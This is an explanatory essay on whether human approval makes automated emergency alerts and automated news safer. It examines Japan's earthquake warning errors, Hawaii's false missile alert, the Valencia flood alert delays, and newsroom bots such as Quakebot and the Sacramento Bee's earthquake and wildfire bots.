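Japan has run public earthquake warnings since 2007. The Japan Meteorological Agency issues both "forecasts" and "warnings". Forecasts go out for fairly small earthquakes, sometimes based on data from a single station, and factories use them to control machinery. Warnings go to the public when the predicted shaking is at least "lower 5" on Japan's scale, which tops out at 7. In 2024 the agency issued 1,215 forecasts and 33 warnings, according to Noguchi's *2024年の緊急地震速報の発表状況および6月3日の石川県能登地方の地震による過大予測への対応*.

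On 1 August 2016, a failed power unit at one station near Tokyo Bay produced a false forecast of the strongest possible shaking over a wide area. The Japan Meteorological Agency announced in *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016) that the software would reject physically impossible readings and cap the magnitude. It also stopped using 15 stations with similar power units until the repair was ready.

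Other errors came from real earthquakes. After the great earthquake of 2011, the software repeatedly mistook aftershocks that struck at almost the same time for one large earthquake, and it did so again in 2016. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の技術的改善について* (2023) describes a remedy in which a single improved method of locating earthquakes would replace several methods whose results the software had sometimes combined wrongly.

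It didn't end the overestimates. In June 2024, the system briefly located a magnitude 6.0 earthquake too deep and in the wrong place. It therefore predicted that the strong wave would arrive later than it did, misidentified that wave as the weak one, and calculated a magnitude of 7.4. Warnings went out across a large part of the country. Noguchi describes a possible fix, still under study at the time, that compares horizontal and vertical motion to tell the waves apart.

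In August 2025, a safeguard in Japan's earthquake warning software caused it to briefly estimate a magnitude 4.6 earthquake at 6.4. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025) explains that when a seabed instrument exceeded its range, the software held its last readings constant for a few seconds. The software estimates magnitude from how far the ground has moved, which it calculates by integrating acceleration twice. A constant acceleration *a* over *t* seconds gives a displacement of ½*at*², so holding a reading for four seconds instead of one makes the apparent movement sixteen times as large. The agency corrected the range setting and put the two affected stations back into use a week later.

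Two false messages followed, both caused by distant earthquakes. In one, on 8 June 2026, the system issued a forecast, but not a public warning, for a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Japan that did not exist. It had picked up waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake that struck near the Philippines seven minutes earlier. In *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026), the Japan Meteorological Agency promised to study better ways of recognising distant earthquakes.

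On 16 October 2026, Japan's weather agency warned the public of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. The largest ever recorded by instruments, in Chile in 1960, was a 9.5. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, 160 km down, and AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) reports that the software had placed it near the Kuril Islands, closer to Japan. The system predicted shaking of intensity 7, but the strongest recorded was 1. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes, but it had already disrupted trains. Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) calls it the first public warning that the agency has cancelled.

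The agency finished its repairs by 17 November. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* describes two faults. A programming defect let the software use one epicentre to calculate the magnitude and another to calculate the shaking. A mistake during a system update also made the magnitude calculation include distant earthquakes it should have excluded. If the cap on magnitude promised in 2016 was still in force, it was too high to stop a 9.9.

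Japan's agency has been open about these failures and quick to repair most of them, and the repairs seem worthwhile. But each one fixed the fault that had just appeared, and the next error had a different cause. A human reviewer probably wouldn't have helped much, except perhaps with the 9.9, where the number alone was suspicious, and a machine can check for that instantly.

### How long should the machine wait?

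A machine can also wait a second or two before sending an alert. On 24 August 2026, the Institute of Care-life, a Chengdu laboratory that runs a warning network in China, alerted users to a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan five seconds after the ground began to move. One second later its estimate was 6.4, and a second after that 3.7, according to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026). China's official network put the earthquake at 4.7. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic, but people in a ring about 8 km wide would have had no warning, because the strong waves travel that far in two seconds.

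As a general rule, though, a two-second wait would do little for safety. At Willits the first estimate was the best one. In Türkiye and off Cape Mendocino, waiting for a better estimate would have delayed alerts that people already needed. A more promising approach is to delay only suspicious messages, such as those sent when the estimate is changing wildly or the triggering stations share a data link. This still needs testing against past earthquakes, since a large real earthquake can also produce odd readings at first.

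### Where people do the checking instead

Much of the human work is maintenance. California's network has 1,115 planned stations, about 95% of them built, and Cal OES reports that around 30% need attention every month, for anything from a software update to a severed cable or a dead solar panel. Weather, pests, fires and vandals damage them. The Carson City alert started with equipment of this kind, so a technician who finds a bad power supply in time may prevent more false alerts than an official watching the outgoing messages could. Location also matters, because an instrument in a busy town is useful but its triggers are less trustworthy.

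Engineers can test the software by replaying old recordings through it, as Google's researchers and Marcou and colleagues did with the Türkiye earthquake. Replays are most useful before an update goes live. If the Japanese agency had run a few distant, deep earthquakes through its updated software, it might have found the mistake that later contributed to the 9.9. A good test set would include real earthquakes and broken data, such as dead links, frozen readings, and two stations failing together. Some of the earthquakes should be large ones that the system must not miss, because a filter strict enough to block every false trigger will also block some real earthquakes.

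People also review messages after release. ShakeAlert automatically produces a summary for every earthquake it estimates at magnitude 3.5 or larger. People review the summaries for magnitude 4.0 and above before USGS posts them, but most of the smaller ones go unreviewed. This review can catch a wrong magnitude or a misplaced epicentre in time to fix the cause.

Reviewing messages after they are sent can't reveal an earthquake that the system failed to detect, because there is no message to review. To find missed earthquakes, ShakeAlert's scientists compare its output with the USGS catalogue, which analysts compile later from complete recordings. Even a perfect match doesn't show whether phones rang, so Saunders and Wald asked phone users.

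## Does a human approver make emergency alerts safer?

Floods, fires and missiles usually leave more time than earthquakes do, so an official can approve each alert before it goes out. Officials have sometimes approved alerts that were false or went to the wrong people, and have sometimes held back true alerts until people were already dying.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

In 2017, Hawaii's emergency management agency began preparing for a missile attack from North Korea. Its staff practised a checklist that started with a phone call from the US military's Pacific Command and ended with a test message that only FEMA's alert network would receive. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's inquiry, counted 26 successful practices. Civil Beat (2018) reported that six drills took place in the eight days before the false alert.

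The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, also investigated. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), written by an FCC lawyer, describes what happened that Saturday morning.

At the 8:00 a.m. shift change, the night supervisor mentioned a drill, but the day supervisor thought it was for the night staff and was not there to oversee it. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used the script of a real alert, including "this is not a drill".

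Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 this officer picked the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software showed a prompt to confirm sending "this Alert", as it also did for tests, and the officer clicked yes. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its staff could not at first rule out a misclick. In its final report, the FCC accepted that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

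The officer's own phone sounded at 8:08. A minute later the agency's director told the governor that the alert was false. The officer "just sat there", according to Oliveira, and a colleague took over the mouse. The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12. This stopped equipment from sending it again, but did not remove the message from phones or notify anyone of the error. The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor, who did not know his Twitter password, shared it at 8:24.

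At 8:27 the staff met to discuss sending a correction through the alert system itself. They phoned FEMA at 8:30 to ask which category of message to use, and everyone on the call agreed on one within 45 seconds. A manager logged in at 8:31 to write the correction, and phones received it at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

Staff spent very little of that delay finding out the truth. They knew about the mistake by 8:08, but 19 minutes passed before they met about a second alert, and writing and sending it took another 14 minutes. Oliveira found that the agency called FEMA for advice it wrongly believed it needed. The agency's planners had already noticed that the missile checklist needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had written one.

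### What a second person can catch

Hawaii then required two officers to log in and approve every alert and test. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the FCC's testimony to the Senate, argues that a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only the sender thought the threat was real. That is convincing in this case, because the other two officers had heard the word "exercise" and either could have stopped the message.

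The rule would help much less if the call were wrong. Two officers who hear the same recording can confirm what they heard, but not that a missile is coming. If the night supervisor had left out the word "exercise", all three might have believed the threat. To catch that error, they would need a separate source, such as a call back to Pacific Command on a known number. The agency's director reached Pacific Command at 8:10, three minutes after the alert. A missile would take roughly 20 minutes to fly from North Korea to Hawaii, so a call like that would use up a good part of the time people have to find shelter.

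It also matters whether the software enforces a two-person rule. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a second state review, found that some shifts in Hawaii already required two people for a missile alert, but the software let one person send it. WGBH (2018) reported the same gap between procedure and software at other agencies. Oliveira recommended requiring a supervisor's password, but that guarantees only a second login. Laboratory research on inattentive reviewers suggests that an officer who approves test after test may stop reading them.

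A second approver does not speed up a correction. Hawaii separately prepared a correction template, which should remove most of the 14 minutes spent writing and sending the correction. The FCC also recommended that agencies correct a false alert through the same channels that carried it, since a tweet reaches only a fraction of the people whose phones received the alert.

### Los Angeles: the right map on the screen

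On 9 January 2025, while two large fires burned in Los Angeles County, a third started in West Hills. At 3:56 p.m. county staff sent an evacuation warning meant for West Hills and nearby Calabasas and Agoura Hills. It went to nearly 10 million county residents and some people in neighbouring counties, according to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025).

Staff had selected the right area. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that it knew of nothing unusual on the screen while they drafted and sent the message. The error appears to have come afterwards. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), the outline of the area never reached the part of FEMA's network that sends alerts to phones. Without an outline, the alert went to the whole county, and the software did not warn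 staff that the outline was missing.

Genasys, which supplies the software, blamed a network disruption but could not reproduce the error. Its chief executive told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he didn't know whether the software was at fault. Garcia's report suggested that the county's independent review of the fires investigate further, but the review left the alert out. A county official said the review covered only the two larger fires, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

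A second approver looking at the same screen would have seen the same correct map. The error could be caught only by checking what the federal network had received. Genasys has since added a prompt that warns the sender when an alert is about to go countywide. The prompt covers the error that occurred, but not an outline that arrives in the wrong place or with a piece missing. A better safeguard would be for the software to retrieve the area from the network and compare it with the one the sender drew, which a computer can do almost instantly.

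The wording made things worse because it announced an evacuation warning for "your area", so people 50 km from the fire couldn't tell from the text that it wasn't for them. The congressional report, quoted by the Long Beach Post, suggested naming Calabasas and Agoura Hills instead. An approver could have caught this problem because the vague phrase was visible in the text.

The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later, much faster than Hawaii. But over the following days, phones kept receiving old alerts even though none were active. Emails obtained by ABC News show officials trying and failing to stop them. The county first said that cell towers were sending stored messages as their power came back. Garcia's office later rejected that explanation and blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of a shared number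 identifying each message.

A phone is supposed to ignore an alert it has already shown, which it recognises by an identification number. Each carrier assigns its own numbers, so a phone that moves to another carrier's network can treat the same alert as a new one. One carrier also used different numbers for each generation of its own network. The FCC (2026) called these differences in numbering a potential source of some of the duplicate alerts in Los Angeles and proposed giving each alert a single number across all networks.

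### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a camera system that uses AI to look for guns flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's safety staff looked at the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. The principal had also received the alert. She didn't realise they had cancelled it and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed officers handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old, who had been holding an empty crisp packet.

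The reviewers were right and quick, but this made no difference because the principal acted on the original alert. Omnilert, which makes the system, said the process had worked as intended because the software had passed a possible threat to people for checking. That covers the detection but not the response. One remedy would be to show the alert only to the reviewers until they have decided, but that would delay the response when the gun is real. Another would be to send the cancellation to everyone who received the alert and have the police dispatcher check the alert's current status before sending officers. The second seems better because it doesn't slow down a true alert.

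### Valencia: an alert that waited for authorisation

On 29 October 2024, floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. Many died near the Poyo ravine, a normally dry channel that runs through towns south of the city. The regional government was responsible for sending alerts to phones. The times below come mainly from MITECO (2024), a chronology by Spain's environment ministry. The ministry oversees the river authority and the weather agency, and is a party to the dispute over blame. The other times come from court testimony and press reconstructions.

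| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | The weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level, for part of the province |
| 12:07 p.m. | The river authority emails regional emergency staff that the Poyo is carrying 264 cubic metres of water per second and rising |
| 4:13 p.m. | The authority emails a new reading of 28.7, and falling |
| 4:26–6:28 p.m. | Rain gauges at Chiva and on the Poyo set off seven automatic alarms |
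| 5:45 p.m. | An emergency official has drafted an alert, according to his testimony |
| About 6:00 p.m. | The Poyo starts to overflow |
| 6:36 p.m. | The technician who will validate the alert first hears of plans to send one |
| 6:43 p.m. | The river authority emails that the Poyo is carrying 1,686 cubic metres per second and rising |
| 8:11 p.m. | Phones receive the alert |

By 8:11 the worst-hit districts were already completely flooded, according to *Assessing the Public Service Role of News Reporting*, an academic study of that day's news coverage.

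Jorge Suárez, the official who drafted the text, testified in December 2025 that doubts about the wording, a video call with mayors, and corrections to words and accents in the Spanish and Valencian versions had delayed the alert (Rallo, 2025, *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*). He also said that Salomé Pradas, the regional interior minister, opposed sending it before the mayors knew about it. Another technician testified that Pradas had ordered staff to send nothing until she authorised it (Ara, *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*). The case is still open, but if these accounts are accurate, the alert stayed in draft for almost two and a half hours while people reviewed it.

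The officials were also watching the wrong river, the Magro, where they feared a dam might break. Between 5 and 6 p.m. the emergency phone line took 2,438 calls, but the overwhelmed technicians did not tell their superiors about the Poyo, according to Ara Balears' *DANA in the Valencian Country*.

The regional government has blamed the national agencies for not keeping it informed. The timeline partly supports this, since the river authority sent no flow reading for the Poyo between 4:13 and 6:43 p.m., while the flow rose almost sixtyfold. But the rain alarms and phone calls continued during that time, and the investigating judge has held that the agencies supplied enough information, according to Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025). The gap in readings also can't explain why another 88 minutes passed between the 6:43 email and the alert.

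Approval did not make the message accurate either. Two hours of editing improved the accents in the text but did not correct its advice, which was to avoid travelling in the province. The judge called the alert late and wrong in its content, because many victims died at home or in garages as well as in the street (La Marea, 2025). More recently, she described staying indoors as the wrong advice for people on ground floors and in garages (Marco, 2026).

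If software had sent an alert whenever a reading on the Poyo passed the highest of the river authority's three alarm levels, one would have gone out at 12:07 p.m., for a rise that soon subsided, and another at 6:43 p.m. The second would have come 88 minutes before the real alert, but after the ravine had started to overflow. People who had received the midday alert might have taken the evening one less seriously, or they might have stayed out of their garages all afternoon. A rule based on the rain gauges could have sent an alert at 4:26 p.m., nearly four hours before the real one, but it would also go off on many wet days without floods.

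Valencia's more recent record is mixed. In September 2026, a flood alert reached phones at 10:08 p.m., after streets had flooded and the airport had closed, and victims of the 2024 floods said it was late again (Cerrada, *Las víctimas de la DANA estallan por la "tardanza" del ES-Alert*, 2026). For a storm the following month, the region sent six alerts, starting two days ahead (El Plural, *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, the mayor of Benetússer told the court that an earlier alert in 2024 would have saved lives (RTVE, *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera llegado antes*, 2026).

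### Texas and Altadena: alerts in the night

An approval step is least reliable at night, when the approver may be asleep. Early on 4 July 2025, a flood on the Guadalupe River in Texas killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, including 27 campers and counsellors at a summer camp. The National Weather Service had sent a flash flood warning to phones at 1:14 a.m. without needing the county's approval, and a more urgent one at 4:03.

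The county's own alerts depended on local staff. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter radioed to request a message to residents of Hunt, a riverside community, through CodeRED, an opt-in alert service. The dispatcher answered that a supervisor would have to approve it, according to a recording that the television station KSAT obtained. Some residents received a message about an hour later, and others not until after 10 a.m. The county's emergency coordinator told state legislators that month that he had been ill and asleep until about 5:30.

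No one can know how many people a faster county message would have saved. The 1:14 warning reached phones in time, but many people slept through it, had no signal or did not see a reason to leave. A message that named Hunt and told people to climb to higher ground might have been more persuasive. The request came from a firefighter at the scene, and nothing suggests that the supervisor had better information. A rule that let dispatchers send a prepared message as soon as a responder asked for one would have removed the wait for the supervisor.

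In Los Angeles County, alerts that came too late did more harm than the one sent to everybody. The Eaton Fire started on the evening of 7 January 2025. One family in west Altadena left at about 10 p.m., but the first alert for their neighbourhood didn't reach their phone until after 3 a.m. (Fortune, 2025). Nearly all the people the fire killed were in west Altadena. An independent review for Los Angeles County (2025) found that the emergency management office was badly understaffed and that the county's policies on evacuation warnings were outdated, contradictory and unclear about who was responsible for issuing them. Such uncertainty can delay an alert because each official may wait for another to approve it.

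### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

When officials hesitate, it is often because they fear that a false alarm will reduce public trust. In *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, the FCC's testimony to the House of Representatives, Fowlkes (2018) described Hawaii's false alert as a cry of "wolf" that had damaged the credibility of warnings. The claim is plausible, but Fowlkes did not measure the effect. The best evidence on whether false alarms reduce trust comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

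*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms, while accounting for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. A strength of the study is that it counts deaths rather than asking people what they would do, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect casualties, such as how well people can see a tornado coming.

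Surveys disagree about whether behaviour explains those deaths. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, but their beliefs about the false alarm rate didn't match the actual rate and didn't predict what they did. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning. The link between perceived inaccuracy and lower trust held for missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so holding back a doubtful warning can also damage trust.

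Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States across four surveys for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that neither a county's false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads using advice whose error rate varied. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice or how good their decisions were. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were told the probability of freezing.

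A high rate of false alarms probably reduces response somewhat, but not enough to justify long delays in a serious emergency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flood kills 10 people without an alert and 4 with one. If alerting early produces more false alarms and they raise the 4 deaths by 29%, the top of Simmons and Sutter's range, about 5 people die. A cautious policy that avoids the false alarms but misses some floods averages 4 deaths plus 6 times the share of floods it misses, which is worse if it misses more than about one flood in five.

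That conclusion depends on alerts being as effective as in the example. For tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size, so the weather service could not save lives simply by issuing more or fewer warnings. None of these studies covers a single spectacular error like Hawaii's. People may forgive such an error as a one-off, or they may turn off alerts on their phones and miss all later ones.

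### Alerts drafted by AI

Choosing the words took up much of the delay in Valencia and part of the delay in Hawaii, and language models could write them faster. But *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes an emergency manager in an Alabama county who asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where Hurricane Isaias might threaten the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow band of violent wind, and published the result, which was wrong. In October 2026, after the hurricane had made landfall, a meteorologist told Laura Myers, who runs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, about the graphic.

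The manager who approved this graphic had also asked for it. The manager wanted people to take the risk seriously, and the graphic served that purpose, but the manager lacked the meteorological knowledge to check it. A call to the local weather office before publication would have been a real review, and there was probably time for one because forecasters had been tracking the hurricane.

Most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think many staff already use it. It appeals to them because emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out information the public needs. A ban that people ignore is risky because staff who hide their use of a chatbot are unlikely to ask a colleague to check what it wrote.

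An agency can get much of the benefit of a model without having it write anything during the emergency. Months ahead, the agency can use the model to draft flood, fire and "all clear" messages in plain language and in every language it needs, and have specialists check the advice for someone in a basement as well as someone on a third floor. During the emergency, staff fill in only the place and time. Someone still needs to check those two details against the original source, because a quick reading would miss the wrong river name in a fluent message.

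## What goes wrong when news is published automatically?

Newsrooms have used software to write short reports since at least the early 2010s, mostly on subjects where the facts arrive as a list, such as earthquakes, baseball games and company earnings. Late news usually does less harm than a late evacuation notice, so editors tend to have time to check a story before publishing it. Publishers have still released a lot of unchecked text, and some of its errors would have taken seconds to find.

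### How a template bot works

The Los Angeles Times has used Quakebot since about 2012 to write earthquake reports by filling in a template. Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the paper, built it because people who feel shaking want to know immediately what it was.

Quakebot copies an earthquake's magnitude, location, depth and time from the emails of a USGS notification service that anyone can join, and compares them with thresholds that Schwencke chose. In 2014 the minimum magnitude was 2.5 in Los Angeles County, 3.0 elsewhere in California, 4.5 elsewhere in the United States, and 6.0 abroad. If an earthquake qualifies, the software puts the values into sentences that Schwencke wrote in advance, describes a depth of 8 km as "shallow", and counts recent earthquakes nearby. In an interview for WFAE's *Breaking News* (2014), Schwencke called Quakebot "Mad Libs for Earthquakes",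 after a party game in which players fill the gaps in a ready-made story. The software then places the text in the paper's publishing system and, as Beaujon (2014) reported, alerts copy editors that a story is ready.

On 17 March 2014 an earthquake woke Schwencke at 6:25 a.m., and by the time he reached his computer a draft was waiting. He glanced over it and published it, within three minutes by his own estimate in Slate (2014). The Los Angeles Times beat the Los Angeles Daily News by three minutes and LA Weekly by nine, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014). The draft gave the magnitude as 4.7, which USGS later lowered to 4.4, and included the useless fact that the epicentre was 348 miles from Sacramento. By noon staff had updated the story 71 times.

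A template limits errors mostly to the data that fills its blanks, because a journalist wrote the sentences. But if the USGS email supplying that data is false, the story will be false too, and it will read just like a true one. Schwencke told Slate that Quakebot sometimes wrote up false USGS alerts, three years before it wrote up a false alert about a very large earthquake.

### The 1925 earthquake

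On 29 June 1925 a magnitude 6.8 earthquake wrecked much of Santa Barbara, California, and killed 13 people. In June 2017 researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) were correcting its location, which was about six miles off in the official database. An edit to an old record should not alert anyone, but according to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the notification software misread the date and changed the year to 2025. At 4:49 p.m. on 21 June it emailed subscribers as if the earthquake were new. An early GantNews report gave a different explanation, citing a Caltech spokeswoman who attributed the wrong year to a seismologist.

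The Los Angeles Times had published a Quakebot story and a tweet by 4:52, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017). The Times' list of corrections, which iMediaEthics reproduced, shows that it marked the story as wrong at 4:55, but the Associated Press, in Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017), reported a retraction after 20 minutes. The Times also deleted the tweet. USGS announced the error on Twitter soon after the alert but took about an hour to email its subscribers a correction.

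At least three checks would have stopped the story, and the easiest was to check the date. Boing Boing's *LA Times accidentally reports 6.8 earthquake in Santa Barbara* (2017) reproduces the email, which dated the earthquake eight years in the future. One line of code could reject any earthquake dated in the future or more than an hour ago. Other newsrooms got the same email, and the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* reports that, because of the date, few reacted to it.

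Software could also have looked up the earthquake's identification number on the USGS website in about a second. The earthquake never appeared there, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, because the fault was in the email system.

Nobody had reported any shaking, either. Millions of people, including the paper's own staff, would have felt a magnitude 6.8 earthquake there. The supposed epicentre was 145 km from central Los Angeles, and strong waves cover that distance in about 36 seconds. USGS emails generally take longer, so anyone in the newsroom could have known something was wrong before opening the message.

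These checks work less well on some other errors. In May 2015, waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan led USGS's systems to report several earthquakes in northern California that had not happened. Japan's warning system made the same mistake in June 2026. The false California reports had the right date and appeared on the USGS website.

| Check | The 1925 earthquake, sent in 2017 | Phantom earthquakes, 2015 |
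|---|---|---|
| Is the date current? | Stops it | Doesn't help |
| Does the USGS website list it? | Stops it | Doesn't help |
| Has anyone reported shaking? | Stops it | Probably stops the largest, which had magnitudes above 5 |

The check for reported shaking works in both cases because it is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on USGS's earthquake data. It can't confirm a small earthquake in the desert, which nobody would feel, but a newspaper loses little by holding that story back.

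A newsroom could also wait before publishing. USGS seismologists usually cancel phantom earthquakes within 5 to 15 minutes, so a 15-minute hold would keep most of them out of the news. But it would also use up the three-minute lead that made Quakebot worth having, and it would fail if the cancellation didn't arrive, as happened in 2015 when a software fault kept USGS's cancellations from reaching email subscribers. Waiting for a seismologist to confirm the earthquake is safer, but errors can still get through. In April 2012 the seismologist on duty reviewed a report that put a real earthquake in the wrong place, released it again as confirmed, and deleted it about 11 minutes later.

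After the 2017 error, Robert de Groot of USGS told iMediaEthics that the agency had added a step in which a person confirms automatic alerts. That step can't have covered every alert, because in November 2020 USGS sent a notification of a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in California after its software misread waves from one in Nevada. A person caused another error in March 2020, when an analyst saving a phantom earthquake for quality review accidentally released it.

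### Did an editor approve the story?

Published accounts conflict on whether a person reviewed Quakebot's stories before they went out. According to Business Insider's *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles*, Schwencke said in 2014 that Quakebot published automatically if an earthquake in Los Angeles reached magnitude 6.0, and that anything smaller went to the copy desk. Slate and the Columbia Journalism Review described drafts that waited for a person, and neither mentioned an exception for large earthquakes. In 2017 an LA Times spokesperson told iMediaEthics that "An editor reviews each Quakebot before it is published." But Gizmodo and a Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News both called the 1925 story "automatically published".

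The timing doesn't show whether a person published the story. It appeared between one and three minutes after the email, depending on the account. In 2014 Schwencke took about three minutes to get out of bed and publish a story, so an editor already at a desk could have published this one in that time, though one minute would have left little time to do more than click "publish".

It isn't clear whether an editor approved the story before publication. A magnitude of 6.8 is above the threshold for automatic publication, but Schwencke's rule was for Los Angeles and may not have extended to the sea off Santa Barbara. The paper may also have changed the rule between 2014 and 2017, or changed it after the error and then described the new practice to iMediaEthics. The paper called the tweet "automated", so the tweet could have gone out unchecked even if an editor approved the story.

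An editor reviewed two later Los Angeles Times earthquake reports before publication, according to notes under the paper's report on a small earthquake in Brea (2020) and under *Small earthquake in Santa Monica Bay causes weak shaking along coast* (2025). These notes don't show whether editors reviewed its earlier reports.

The right fix depends on which account is true. If the story went out automatically, the paper had exempted reports of the biggest earthquakes from review. There is a reason to do that, because readers most want information when a big earthquake hits, and editors may be taking cover. But a false report of a big earthquake also does the most harm, and reports of big earthquakes are more likely to be false than they look. Los Angeles has an earthquake above 6.0 only a few times a century, so even a very rare software error can account for a sizeable share of the emails that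 report one. The paper could fix this by sending those stories to an editor, or by making the software run the three checks before it publishes.

If an editor did approve the story, a human reviewed it and missed the error. One possible reason is that Quakebot's template in 2014 gave the weekday and the time but not the year. If the paper still used that template in 2017, an editor who read the draft without opening the email would never have seen "2025". The only clue would have been that the draft arrived on a Wednesday afternoon but described an earthquake on "Sunday morning". The spokesperson also described Quakebot's posts as "single-source", so an editor who compared the draft with the email would have found that they matched. In that case, a second editor wouldn't help much. It would be better to show the editor the original email and make them look for reports of shaking.

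Under either account the date check is worth adding, because it costs nothing and works with or without an editor.

### Sacramento, nine years later

Other newsrooms have since built similar bots and had the same problem. In March 2026 USGS's automatic system reported several earthquakes in northern California that had not happened, including a magnitude 3.7 off the coast of Santa Cruz County, and quickly withdrew the reports. The Sacramento Bee's "CA Earthquake Bot" had already published stories about the supposed earthquakes, according to SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026). The stories were still up when SFist reported on them days later, with links to USGS pages that no longer existed.

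Quakebot was better designed in this respect. It matched each later USGS email to the original and alerted editors to any changes. The Bee's bot could have used a retraction to take a story down without an editor.

That same week, the Bee's "CA Wildfire Bot" reported a fire in Ventura County, near Los Angeles, that did not exist. According to SFist, the bot mistook a 500-acre fire in Valencia County, New Mexico, for one in Ventura County. The Bee blamed data from the National Interagency Fire Center, a federal body, and published a correction after the state fire agency, Cal Fire, contacted the paper. Comparing the report with Cal Fire's list of fires would probably have caught the error. This error was potentially more harmful than the false report of a magnitude 3.7 earthquake, because people may evacuate when they read about a fire nearby.

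Together, the two bots publish dozens of stories a day. Reviewing 40 stories at two minutes each would take an editor 80 minutes a day, which is a lot for a local paper but feasible. Reviewing only the stories about wildfires and larger earthquakes would take less time.

The Bee also changed the note under these stories. It used to be a joke that no human journalist had been harmed in the experiment. It now mentions "templates created, reviewed and edited by journalists", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that a journalist had reviewed the story itself.

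### When software writes its own sentences

A language model composes each sentence instead of filling in blanks, so it can get the numbers right and still be wrong about who did what, why, or whether it happened at all. McClatchy, which owns the Bee, also has an AI-powered tool called the Content Scaling Agent. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026), McClatchy's journalists are told that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". That can be true of a template as long as its data is right, but nobody can guarantee it for a language model.

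Longer reports also have more chances to contain an error. Suppose, for illustration, that one sentence in a hundred contains an error and that errors occur independently. A 25-sentence report then has a 22% chance of containing at least one, so a tool that seems accurate sentence by sentence can still produce many faulty reports. A reviewer also has to check 25 sentences instead of five or six values.

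POLITICO, a US political news organisation, published automated "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage, with no human editing, during the 2024 Democratic National Convention and that year's vice-presidential debate. According to Talking Biz News, the union complained that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars, and credited political actions to the wrong people. The union also alleged that POLITICO removed these errors without its usual correction notice. Another tool, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, gave paying subscribers 500-word policy reports that cited POLITICO journalists' work, also with no editor involved.

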